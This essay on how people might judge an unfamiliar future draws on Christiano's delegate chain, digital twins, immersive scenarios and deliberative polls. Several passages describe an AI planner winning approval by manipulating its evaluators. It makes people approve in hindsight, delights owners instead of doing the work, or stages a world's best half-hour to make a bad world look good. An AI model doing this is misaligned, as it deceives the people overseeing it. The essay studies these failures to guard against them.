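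Neither rule helps much in judging the shared-memory plan. The reviewer may not care whose memories she would receive first, so she would accept any of the selves who result. If nearly all of them love sharing memories, averaging their opinions favours the plan. The average would include selves who kept private minds only if she found sharing and not sharing equally acceptable. But she may be unable to compare the two, and the proposal doesn't say whether to average over selves she can't compare.

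Under the rule about familiar conditions, people with private minds should do the judging, because human judgment developed in private minds. But those people are the reviewers, who were looking for a delegate because they couldn't decide.

### Evaluators from outside the world

A planner may also find that changing the people who rate its work is easier than doing the work. Making money for its owners in a competitive economy could be difficult, while making them delighted with whatever they have could be simple. Suppose people from two possible worlds would rate both worlds like this:

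| | Rating by people in the well-run world | Rating by people in the manipulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 7 | 4 |
| Manipulated world | 2 | 10 |

If each world's own people rate it, the manipulated world scores 10 and the well-run world scores 7. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. The evaluator lives in one possible future and asks the planner about the others, as reviewers today would ask about a proposed plan. An evaluator from the well-run world rates her own world 7 and the manipulated one 2, so the planner gains nothing by pleasing the people in the manipulated one.

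The separation removes the reward for pleasing a world's inhabitants, but the chain of delegates still determines who the evaluator is. If that chain has already led into the manipulated world, the evaluator gives that world 10 and the well-run world 4. So this safeguard depends on the earlier ones.

Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluator may have different preferences from everyone in the world she is judging. This might be tolerable for an ordinary world, but for the shared-memory world it brings back the problem of the two idealized advisors, since any evaluator either has not experienced shared memory or may have been changed by it.

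### Approval in foresight and in hindsight

These safeguards are all meant to preserve approval in foresight and avoid relying on approval in hindsight. The two correspond to advance and later approval, but the difference between them is more dangerous when they are used to train or steer an AI system, because a system trained or steered to win approval in hindsight can succeed by changing people until they approve.

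If the planner shows the reviewer a forecast of herself in five years, surrounded by paperclips, she will object and it won't run the paperclip advertisement. But if the planner relies only on her opinion in five years, it will run the advertisement, because by then the advertisement will have persuaded her to approve.

Foresight can unintentionally turn into hindsight when a reviewer voting on a future in advance relies on the verdict of its inhabitants. If the future is full of unfamiliar technologies and customs, she can't tell whether they are happy because things went well or because something altered what they want, and she may end up approving because they are happy. She also relies on their verdict if her information about the future consists of reports they wrote.

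The chain of delegates is an attempt to avoid this. In an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano said he wouldn't necessarily expect to be able to tell whether life was going well for someone in 2030. He would first rely on a person in 2028 to check that 2029 was going well, then defer to a person in 2029 about whether 2030 looked good. Each delegate judges in advance, and only about a world close to their own.

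A series of such approvals can still end somewhere the first person would have refused to go. Suppose each delegate is willing to hand over to someone who cares 1% less about privacy than she does. After 300 handovers, the last delegate gives privacy

$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$$

of its original weight. No single delegate made a choice she would regret, but the first might be appalled by the last. The chain does provide evidence that the change happened in small steps that people accepted at the time, which is more than a satisfaction survey provides. Whether that is enough depends on what persuaded them at each step.

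Christiano suggested that people could decide in advance which influences they want to be open to, and let the AI system protect them from the rest. He acknowledged that the influences people want may be hard to separate from manipulation, because people's views develop through social life, which is partly a competition for status and allies. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has often raised this difficulty. People would surely choose to stay open to conversation with friends, which in the shared-memory world means exchanging memories.

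### Delegates who will probably never exist

Dai also questioned whether an AI system could predict the delegates. An ambitious system needs good predictions about likely futures, because it will have to deal with them. But each delegate picks a favourite from all the possible worlds, so the chain may lead to somebody in a very unlikely one. If each of thirty delegates picks a world that had an even chance of following from the last, the final delegate lives in a world with a probability of about one in a billion. Such a world may have strange features that the system has never needed to understand.

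Christiano replied that he wants delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and ideally can't be told apart from them. He finds very alien delegates frightening, partly because they may behave strangely and would be hard for a system to reason about. He added that the system would reason about distant delegates only in general terms, without predicting anything specific they say.

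Dai's objection about prediction disappears if the planner is accurate, but Christiano's reply limits what the method can do. Someone who remembers a thousand other lives is about as alien as a delegate could be. If reviewers exclude such people, the remaining delegates have private minds and may be no better than the reviewers at judging the shared-memory world.

Dai then asked how anyone would get the last delegate's opinion about what to do today, since she would be busy with her own life. A copy of her could be put in a virtual room and briefed on the past, but the copy would know that she wasn't living in the real world. Christiano would rather ask delegates only what they want for their own futures. The planner would compare how well it could satisfy those wishes in each possible world, and avoid the worlds where it had left itself unable to help.

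He admitted that this doesn't fully work. A delegate may become wiser and realise that something in her past was a mistake. If she says so, the planner will act differently today and she will never exist, so she has a reason to keep quiet. An inhabitant of the shared-memory world who came to think the plan had been wrong would have the same reason, since speaking up would also prevent everyone she loved from existing. People may also look for signs that a predicted future is theirs and favour it.

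### The research programme in 2026

ARC has since moved on to a more basic problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ARC's shift from getting models to report what they know towards the *matching sampling principle*. The goal is to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its internal workings, at least as accurately as one could by running it on many sample inputs.

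In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking for himself, calls the question of what an AI system should ultimately aim for the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He finds a modest aim most plausible, in which the system would help its user stay safe and learn about the world, guided by the user's current preferences, and would leave hard questions to the user's future self. He still considers distinguishing between making the world good and making the user think it is good an unsolved technical problem, and he expects that ARC won't be able to test methods for this for years.

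Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are about explaining how trained models behave, and achieving them would mainly help establish whether a planner is honest. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chain of delegates remains a sketch that nobody has built, and its designers have focused on achieving the honesty it assumes.

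### How well language models predict individuals

Researchers have made more progress on the smaller problem of predicting how a particular living person would answer a question. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as the person interviewed.

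On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the models matched people's answers about 69% of the time. People don't perfectly match themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their answers, so the models did about 85% as well as the people themselves:

$$\frac{0.69}{0.81}\approx 0.85$$

Models given only a person's demographic details scored about 0.71 on this measure. The interviews clearly helped, but much of the accuracy came from demographics. The interview-based models did worse at predicting behaviour in economic games, scoring about 0.66 on a similar scale based on correlations.

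Later work calls such models *digital twins*. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) built them from people's answers to hundreds of questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's do. Detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differed from one another, but barely improved predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

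A model can easily have high accuracy and a low correlation. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time but cannot identify who will say no. Reviewers who want to delegate to their own future selves, rather than the average person's, should therefore pay more attention to the correlation. Stronger models may well do better than the ones in these studies.

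Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't show that a model can predict what someone will think after a transformation. Park and colleagues compared their models with people two weeks later, when hardly anyone had changed much. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, goes through a transformation, and then answers 20 of them differently. A model that repeats her old answers is 80% accurate but misses every change, probably including the change in her verdict on the new life.

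A better test would be to interview people before they emigrate, have a child or join a religious order, and have a model predict their answers several years later. To show that the model captures how the experience changes people, its predictions would have to be more accurate than two simple baselines. One repeats each person's old answers, and the other adjusts them by the average change among others who had the same experience. Nobody has yet exchanged memories, so there is no average change to use for the shared-memory plan, and researchers could not check the model's predictions until some people had already been transformed.

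## Experiencing a proposed future through immersive scenarios

A reviewer who defers to a predicted future self still learns about the new life at second hand. She could instead spend time in a part of the proposed world that designers have built from rooms, objects, actors or virtual reality. Futures researchers call this practice *experiential futures*. It is a response to the failure of imagination that L. A. Paul described, because the reviewer no longer has to picture the world by herself.

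### Four rooms in Honolulu

In 2005, Hawaii's legislature asked a research centre at the University of Hawaii to help residents think about what the islands could become by 2050. Two of its researchers, Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan, knew that many people find written scenarios dry or irrelevant, so they used immersive ones instead, which Candy (2010) describes in *The Futures of Everyday Life*.

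They started from four general directions a society can take, and wrote a history for each that led from the present to 2050. They then picked one occasion in each world that would suggest how the rest of it worked, much as a film set suggests a city beyond the edge of the frame. Visitors also had a part to play:

| Direction | Scene | Visitors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Two corporations debate each other in the race for governor | Electors who question them and vote |
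| Collapse | A military government swears in new citizens | Refugees from sinking Pacific islands |
| Discipline | A class teaches people to make hemp clothes and fuel from algae | Citizens on compulsory duty |
| Transformation | A clinic offers free enhancements to body and mind | Unmodified humans, the unhappiest people alive |

About 530 people came to the event in August 2006. Each spent up to half an hour in one room, discussed it in a small group, and then visited a second room. The centre's director, Jim Dator, said the purpose was "to get you out of the present" (Hoover, 2006, *Taking a peek into Hawai'i's future*).

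The transformation room most resembles the shared-memory plan. Its staff said that unmodified people were dragging down the Global Happiness Index, and satisfied customers described their new lives. One had turned green and could live mostly on sunlight. But the visitors couldn't experience this themselves, so they were in much the same position as reviewers reading testimony from a world they can't enter.

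Of the 287 people who returned an exit survey, 94% agreed that the experience "was thought provoking and motivates me to take action", though Candy points out that this question combines two different things. The survey also gives little reason to prefer rooms to speeches, since 94% agreed that the presentations and speakers had given them new information and perspectives. Strong agreement was slightly higher for the rooms, at 60% against 55%. Nobody compared the visitors with people who had read the same scenarios on paper, or tested whether the visitors understood the four worlds better afterwards. Candy also suggests that the order of the rooms may have mattered, and leaves that to future research.

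Candy (2016), in *Ghosts of futures past*, remembers the discussions as unusually energetic. One man was so disturbed by how the military government exploited Hawaiian culture that he interrupted the scene to argue. Candy calls the political results underwhelming, though he blames this on the wider project. The event seems to have made people care about distant possibilities, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they judged those possibilities well.

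### Meeting an older self

Psychologists have run better-controlled experiments on a narrower kind of scenario, in which a person meets an older version of themselves. Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, had 50 young people look into a virtual-reality mirror. Half saw their present face and half saw their face aged to about 70. Afterwards, everyone divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others.

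The evidence is weaker than the doubled figure suggests. The result was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect will be in the expected direction. A second experiment, with 21 people, compared seeing one's own aged face with seeing a stranger's. To hide the experiment's purpose, the money questions were presented as a separate study. People who had seen their own aged face were again more patient, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

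In 2018, some of the same researchers tried the idea on 48,853 people with retirement accounts in Mexico. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports that half received ordinary reminders to save, while half were invited to take a selfie and see it aged. The invitations had no significant effect on the two main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, which were whether people signed up for regular deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. The researchers later decided to analyse one-time contributions separately, and found that 1.7% of the invited group made one, compared with 1.5% of the reminder group. Only 28% of those invited took a selfie, so the effect on people who saw their older face could be larger.

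Effects on other behaviour are also uncertain. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022) found that convicted offenders reported less drinking and overspending a week after meeting an aged avatar of themselves than they had before, but they may have changed for other reasons. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 321 students to meet their future self in an app, to meet it in virtual reality, or only to set goals. Students who met their future self could picture it more vividly and felt closer to it, but both gains had shrunk six months later. Their self-defeating behaviour didn't improve compared with the goal-setting group's. This makes the earlier result less persuasive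 but doesn't refute it, because students differ from offenders.

In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), people aged 18 to 30 answered questions about their past and their hopes, then chatted with a language model that played them at 60, beside a photograph altered to make them look older. The study had 344 participants in four groups. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among those who chatted with their older self, and rose by 0.21 among those who only filled in surveys. People who chatted with an ordinary assistant also became slightly less anxious, and the difference between the two kinds of chat fell just short of statistical significance. Chatting with the older self also made people feel more connected to their future, but it had no significant effect on their optimism or on how much they considered future consequences.

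The comfort may come partly from the model's instructions, which described the older self as successful in the user's chosen career and called for the happiest stories about their family. The instructions also had the model mention that the future might turn out differently. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that an inaccurate picture of the future could influence people's behaviour in harmful ways.

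Users also noticed that their older self seemed to share their values and beliefs, as expected of a character the software built from their own answers. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to save for retirement, since nearly everyone will still want money at 70. But if a reviewer met a version of herself from the shared-memory world, built the same way, that character would have her present values and a few added stories about living there.

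### Speaking for the residents of 2060

Role-play can also change whose interests people defend. In 2015, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried Future Design, a method developed by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues. Residents met in small groups to plan the town's future up to 2060. Some groups argued as themselves, while the organisers asked the others to imagine that they had travelled to 2060 and to argue as residents of that time. The groups then negotiated a joint list of proposals. Saijo and his colleagues reported that the groups speaking as residents of 2060 gave more weight to projects whose benefits would take decades to appear, while the others mostly started from the town's current problems.

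Only a few groups took part in Yahaba, and people told to speak for the future may favour it simply because that is their role. This bias could still be useful in a town hall, where future residents otherwise have no advocate. The Yahaba exercise differs from a consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts, because some of its citizens spoke for future residents.

The method depends on the role-players knowing roughly what the people they play will want. Someone in Yahaba can safely assume that a resident of 2060 will need clean water. A reviewer asked to speak for the inhabitants of the shared-memory world would have to invent their opinion of privacy, based only on her experience of having a private mind. She might portray them as missing privacy or as glad to be rid of it, and nobody could tell from her performance whether she was right.

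### What a blindfold leaves out

Unlike the futures experiments, disability simulations can be compared with the experience of people who have the disability. Teachers often have students briefly wear a blindfold or use a wheelchair to learn what a disability is like. The psychologist Arielle Silverman, who has been blind since birth, writes in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* that she always thought of blindness as an ordinary part of herself and wanted to understand why others feared it.

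Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, had students do everyday tasks blindfolded and then asked them about blind people's abilities. Other students simulated a different impairment, simulated none, or watched someone else wear the blindfold. The students who had worn it judged blind people less capable of working and living independently, and expected to adjust more slowly if they went blind themselves. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations*, about half of them thought blind people would have trouble living on their own, compared with about a third of the others.

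A blindfold gives an accurate impression of the first few minutes without sight. Silverman argues in *The Perils of Playing Blind* that it shows the trauma of becoming blind but misses the reality of being blind, which includes years of practice with a cane and a screen reader. Sympathy does not correct this error. In *Crip for a day*, Nario-Redmond and colleagues (2017) found that simulations of several disabilities increased participants' warmth towards disabled people, but left participants feeling more helpless and no keener to interact with them.

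A scenario can copy a world's circumstances without copying the person who has grown used to them. Let $R(c,p)$ be how highly a person $p$ rates life in circumstances $c$. If $c_0$ is today's world, $c_1$ the proposed one, $p_0$ the reviewer now and $p_1$ the person she would be after years in the new world, then the whole change in her rating is

$$R(c_1,p_1)-R(c_0,p_0)=\underbrace{R(c_1,p_0)-R(c_0,p_0)}_{\text{what a brief scenario shows}}+\underbrace{R(c_1,p_1)-R(c_1,p_0)}_{\text{what it leaves out}}$$

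Suppose she rates her present life 7 out of 10 and her first hour of shared memory 2, and the planner predicts that she would rate shared memory 8 after ten years. The scenario lets her experience the loss of 5 but not the predicted gain of 6 that follows. Many affective forecasts go wrong because they neglect adaptation in the same way, but here she also has a vivid experience that seems to support the mistake.

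Much of what a simulation of blindness leaves out is skill. According to CU-Boulder's report on the research, Silverman recommends teaching people good strategies for adapting to blindness and helping them make friends with disabled people. Someone can learn to find a kettle by touch without changing her mind about what makes a life good. If people shared memories, their skills and values would probably change together, because practising would mean absorbing other people's lives.

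A short trial therefore exaggerates the shock, and a long one may change the reviewer's values to suit the proposed future. No trial length is obviously long enough for her to adapt but too short to change her values. If she would reject the plan after a day but approve it after a year, whoever sets the trial's length determines her verdict.

### Who builds the scene

Designers make many other choices that can affect the result. In one of Hershfield and colleagues' experiments, 42 students used a slider to choose how much of their pay to save. Half saw an aged photograph of their own face, which smiled as savings rose and frowned as they fell. The other half saw their present face, which did the opposite. Those who saw the aged face chose to save 6.8% of their pay, and the others 5.2%. Hershfield and colleagues openly describe this as a nudge. When they repeated the experiment with different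 people and expressionless faces, the gap was just as large (6.2% to 4.4%), so the designer could apparently influence people's choices just by deciding which face they saw.

A capable planner would have far more to choose from, and it wouldn't have to show the reviewers anything false. Suppose people in a bad world would rate its half-hours 4 out of 10 on average, people in a good world would rate theirs 6, and in both worlds the ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2. A month contains about 1,000 waking half-hours, and the best of them, like the top score among 1,000 plans, would be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best half-hour in the bad world would therefore score about

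$$4+3.24\times 1.2\approx 7.9$$

which is well above an average half-hour in the good one. A planner that wanted approval could stage that half-hour and truthfully say that it was part of ordinary life.

Candy and Dunagan tried to prevent this kind of bias by showing each future's drawbacks. Hawaiians tended to like the disciplined green future best, so its room had compulsory classes and visitors sat on the floor. The growth room had nuclear power and a casino. This probably stops people from approving a world on its slogan alone. But designers who aim for a mixture of good and bad in every room can make a terrible world look mixed. They also have to recognise a drawback before they can show it, which is harder when the world's inhabitants no longer regard it as one.

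Reviewers could also hire rival designers, one to show a world at its best and another to show it at its worst. Candy staged competing futures side by side partly so that each one's invented details would mislead people less. Rival designers should expose each other's outright omissions, but they would help less with comparing worlds, because a skilled pair could find a delightful half-hour and a dreadful one in almost any world. Some things are also easier to stage than others. Visitors would quickly feel the joy of remembering a dead parent's love as the parent felt it, but they might need decades to notice what a society loses when nobody can think alone.

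With an accurate planner, reviewers could draw scenes at random from the predicted lives of many inhabitants instead of letting designers choose them. The inhabitants' average rating of 25 random half-hours would usually fall within half a point of the true average, which is enough to tell the good world in the example from the bad one. However, a random sample would probably miss rare but very important events. If a certain kind of grief occupies one half-hour in a thousand, 25 scenes would miss it about 98% of the time. The planner could add such events separately, but someone would have to decide which ones matter. The ratings also describe how the scenes feel to the inhabitants, while a reviewer placed in the same scenes would still react as a newcomer.

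The audience can also build the scenario. Candy's *the people who vanished* (2016) describes a two-day workshop at a festival in Arizona, where he and Dunagan produced a scenario with 20 participants. People who have built a scenario know what they left out and how easily they could have made it more cheerful. But they can build only what they can already conceive of, so the method is better suited to exploring a new system of government than a new kind of mind.

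Reviewers can also use their reactions to come up with questions for the planner, without counting those reactions as votes. The man who interrupted the scene in Honolulu objected to something specific. In a staged world where people share memories, a reviewer might be startled to receive a memory that its owner was ashamed of. She could then ask the planner how often that happens, whether the owner could have withheld the memory, and what happens to people who withhold a lot.

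## Public deliberation about unfamiliar technologies

The shared-memory plan would change everyone's life, so the reviewers might want to hear from the public before they vote. Governments have consulted ordinary people about new technologies for decades, as part of *technology assessment*, the study of how a technology is likely to affect society.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing course has become slow and expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling note that researchers often cite this dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work.

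*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gets harder to control partly because people and companies gain an interest in keeping it. It also argues that the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. A new kind of factory may still emit familiar pollutants that regulators know how to limit, and engineers made aviation safer with several layers of protection. Risks are harder to manage when they depend mainly on how people and societies respond to an invention, as they would with shared memory.

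An accurate planner would solve the prediction problem in Collingridge's dilemma, because reviewers could learn the consequences before anyone built anything. But they might still be unable to tell whether those consequences were bad. Carrying out the plan to see whether people later approved wouldn't help much, because by then it would be hard to reverse.

### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark's Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to inform debate and advise politicians. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, describes its best-known method, the *consensus conference*, in which a small panel of citizens questions experts and writes recommendations. It usually works like this:

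1. The organisers recruit a lay panel, usually of 12 to 16 people according to Perko (2025). They use random selection and aim for a mix of backgrounds.
2. The members read an information pack and spend two weekends preparing. Involve's *Consensus Conference* explains that they decide what the main points of debate will be. They also choose which experts to hear, according to a course from the Open University.
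3. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the panel questions experts, officials and campaigners.
4. The panel writes its own report, looking for conclusions that all its members can accept instead of taking a majority vote. It presents the report to politicians and the press.

In March 1999, 14 citizens held a conference on genetically modified (GM) foods. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, they wanted strict regulation but not a ban. They asked for full information for consumers, measures against monopolies, and access to GM plants for developing countries. They also wanted more public research, so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. They saw few direct benefits from GM food but thought some might come later. Participedia has no information on whether the recommendations affected policy.

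Another conference had a clearer effect. Its panel insisted that employers should never require blood tests from job applicants, and Parliament banned the requirement in 1992, partly because of the conference. But such successes seem to have been uncommon. Heierbacher reports a survey in which 75% of members of Parliament knew about consensus conferences, but only 13% of those, or about 10% of all members, thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives.

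Timing was part of the problem, because some of the Board's reports arrived years before Parliament considered the issue and others a few months after it had decided. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, although a private foundation still runs conferences.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

Britain tried to involve far more people in the summer of 2003, when the government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" while deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes six regional events followed by an estimated 400 to 700 local meetings. Participants returned 36,557 questionnaires, and 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, according to a news report reprinted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

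Anyone could take part, so people with strong opinions were more likely to turn up. To check for this, the organisers also recruited ten small groups of people with little previous involvement in the issue. These groups didn't want early commercial planting either, but they favoured delaying the technology over abandoning it and were less certain of their views.

The independent evaluators also commissioned a survey. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the open questionnaires with answers from a representative sample of 1,363 people and found that the open responses did not fully represent public opinion. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts overall opposition to GM food in the survey at 36%, which isn't directly comparable with the 54% because the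 questions differed. Many people were clearly ambivalent. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that 85% of respondents thought not enough was known about long-term health effects, while 56% thought GM crops could help developing countries.

The recruited groups met twice, two weeks apart, and learned about GM crops in between. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the possible medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

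The government never made clear how the debate would affect its decision, and some participants suspected it had already made up its mind. In March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would allow one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, but opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested in field trials. This decision fitted the results of the trials better than it fitted the public's wish to wait.

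### Does deliberation improve people's judgments?

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the average opinion often changes substantially and participants' factual knowledge measurably improves. Participants can also become much less polarised on complex policy questions, though not on issues that are mainly about identity.

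People's opinions might have changed anyway, for example because of the news. Researchers therefore also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. If $D$ is average support among the participants and $C$ is average support in the control group, the effect of deliberation is

$$(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose support for a plan rises from 40% to 55% among participants in a deliberation and from 40% to 48% in a control group. Deliberation then accounts for 7 of the 15 points participants gained. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* for a four-country forum on AI chatbots, with 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108.

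Such comparisons can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, but not that the new opinions are better. In a controlled experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. Britain's recruited groups became more worried about GM crops as they learned more.

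Agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, whether or not participants had first prepared with an AI system. Participants may have persuaded each other with good arguments or just wanted to fit in. In Macy and colleagues' online worlds, participants also came to agree with their own parties, but the positions they agreed on depended on who had answered first. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), by contrast, describes a Taiwanese deliberation in which only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should handle AI's effects on industry.

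The best-supported benefit of deliberation is that participants learn facts, which researchers can test because factual questions have right answers. There is much less evidence that participants' overall judgments improve. Rowe and other evaluators of "GM Nation?" (2008) say that organisers rarely evaluate public engagement and that the evidence is generally poor when they do. An honest planner could give reviewers the facts directly, so factual learning is the benefit of deliberation they would need least.

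### Assemblies and polls on AI

In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 replies. Of the respondents, 177 volunteered for all four days, and a weighted random draw picked 40 of them. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The draw partly corrected for this, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an unusual interest in AI.

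The organisers asked members to identify the most important issues themselves and then propose responses. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a label for work made by people, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted everyone to be free to avoid AI, and they opposed letting AI systems make decisions in people's place. In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, but there was no control group.

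Companies have sponsored deliberative polls about their own products. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses, but became more open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta, which sells smart glasses, worked with the lab on another poll, of 300 Americans and 250 Indians, about AI wearables. The lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports strong support in both countries for letting users control when a device collects data. Indians slightly preferred governments to set the rules for public spaces, while Americans preferred to leave the choice to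 individuals.

These participants could easily picture the products they were discussing. They could also recommend user control, because one person can switch off their glasses without changing anyone else's. User control would help less with shared memory, because other people would still share their memories of someone who refused to take part.

### Legitimacy as a separate reason to consult people

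People defend deliberation for two reasons. One is that it leads to better judgments. The political scientist Nenad Stojanović, who helped run the Swiss assembly, says in EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* that an assembly turns intuitive opinion into reflective judgment. The other is that it makes a decision legitimate, so that even people who disagree with the result have reason to accept it. Legitimacy and good judgment don't always occur together, since a fair vote can choose a bad plan and a dictator can choose a good one.

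The difference matters a great deal if a planner can predict what an assembly would decide, because reviewers who want only the assembly's judgment would then not need to hold the meeting. Today's models can't make such predictions reliably. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents debated in 83 groups of six, but they did not reproduce the real panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed.

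Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI system's predictions can't replace the participation of the people it affects. They doubt that a system could foresee how everyone would respond to it. Even if it could, they argue, an outcome it imposed on the basis of those predictions would lack legitimacy, because people would have had no open procedure for contributing what they know, contesting the decision or demanding reasons for it. They treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are acceptable, not as a benefit to weigh against efficiency.

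They argue partly on practical grounds that laws and markets work only while people accept them, and that people resist or evade arrangements they consider illegitimate. But an accurate planner could include that resistance in its forecast, and might predict very little of it. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The sample was not representative.

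Their argument from disagreement about values is more convincing here. Any single objective favours some values over others, so it settles questions that democracies deliberately leave open. Two people can accept the same forecast of the shared-memory world and still disagree about how much privacy is worth. Correctly predicting who would win that argument doesn't justify preventing it, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't justify cancelling the election.

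Deciding who should take part is harder, because the plan would affect the whole world and most of the people living under it would be born after the vote. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. A similar assembly could represent everyone alive today. Future Design groups like those in Yahaba could speak for later generations, though they could only guess what those generations would want.

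### Framing, experts and influence

Critics object that whoever frames the question can decide much of the answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in a deliberative poll choose among options that someone else has written. Consensus conferences are less vulnerable to this because the citizens set the agenda (Andersen and Jæger, 1999, *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*). But the organisers still choose the topic, and a panel asked how to introduce shared memory safely might never discuss whether anyone should introduce it.

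Lay members also depend on experts for most of what they know. At the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL centre that organised the event, gave the introductory talk on AI and another presentation the next day. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but newcomers to a subject may not notice what a speaker leaves out. One possible remedy is for a panel to call witnesses who disagree with each other. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, considers whether such panels can give affected citizens a way to criticise uncertain or contested scientific advice.

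The complaint about weak influence has the most evidence. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement stays at the margins while others make the important commitments elsewhere. For example, in October 2025, Stanford researchers held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The same month, the governor convened a group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts to rework the law behind closed doors, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). In May 2026, the state replaced the law with a much narrower one, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports.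 The negotiations that produced a plan for the new law took place separately from the poll, though this doesn't prove that the poll had no effect.

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, concludes from a study of Danish politicians and the public that participation should help representative institutions rather than replace them. On this view, a parliament may reject a panel's advice. This works well if the purpose is better judgment, because advice can be sound even if nobody follows it. It works less well if the purpose is legitimacy, because a government can't justify a decision by citing a consultation that had no chance of changing it.

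### When no expert has experience of the outcome

The Danish panel on GM foods could question people who had bred, regulated or campaigned against GM plants. A panel on the shared-memory plan could call neuroscientists to explain the technology and historians to explain how ideas of privacy have changed. Neither these experts nor the panel would know what it is like to live without a private mind.

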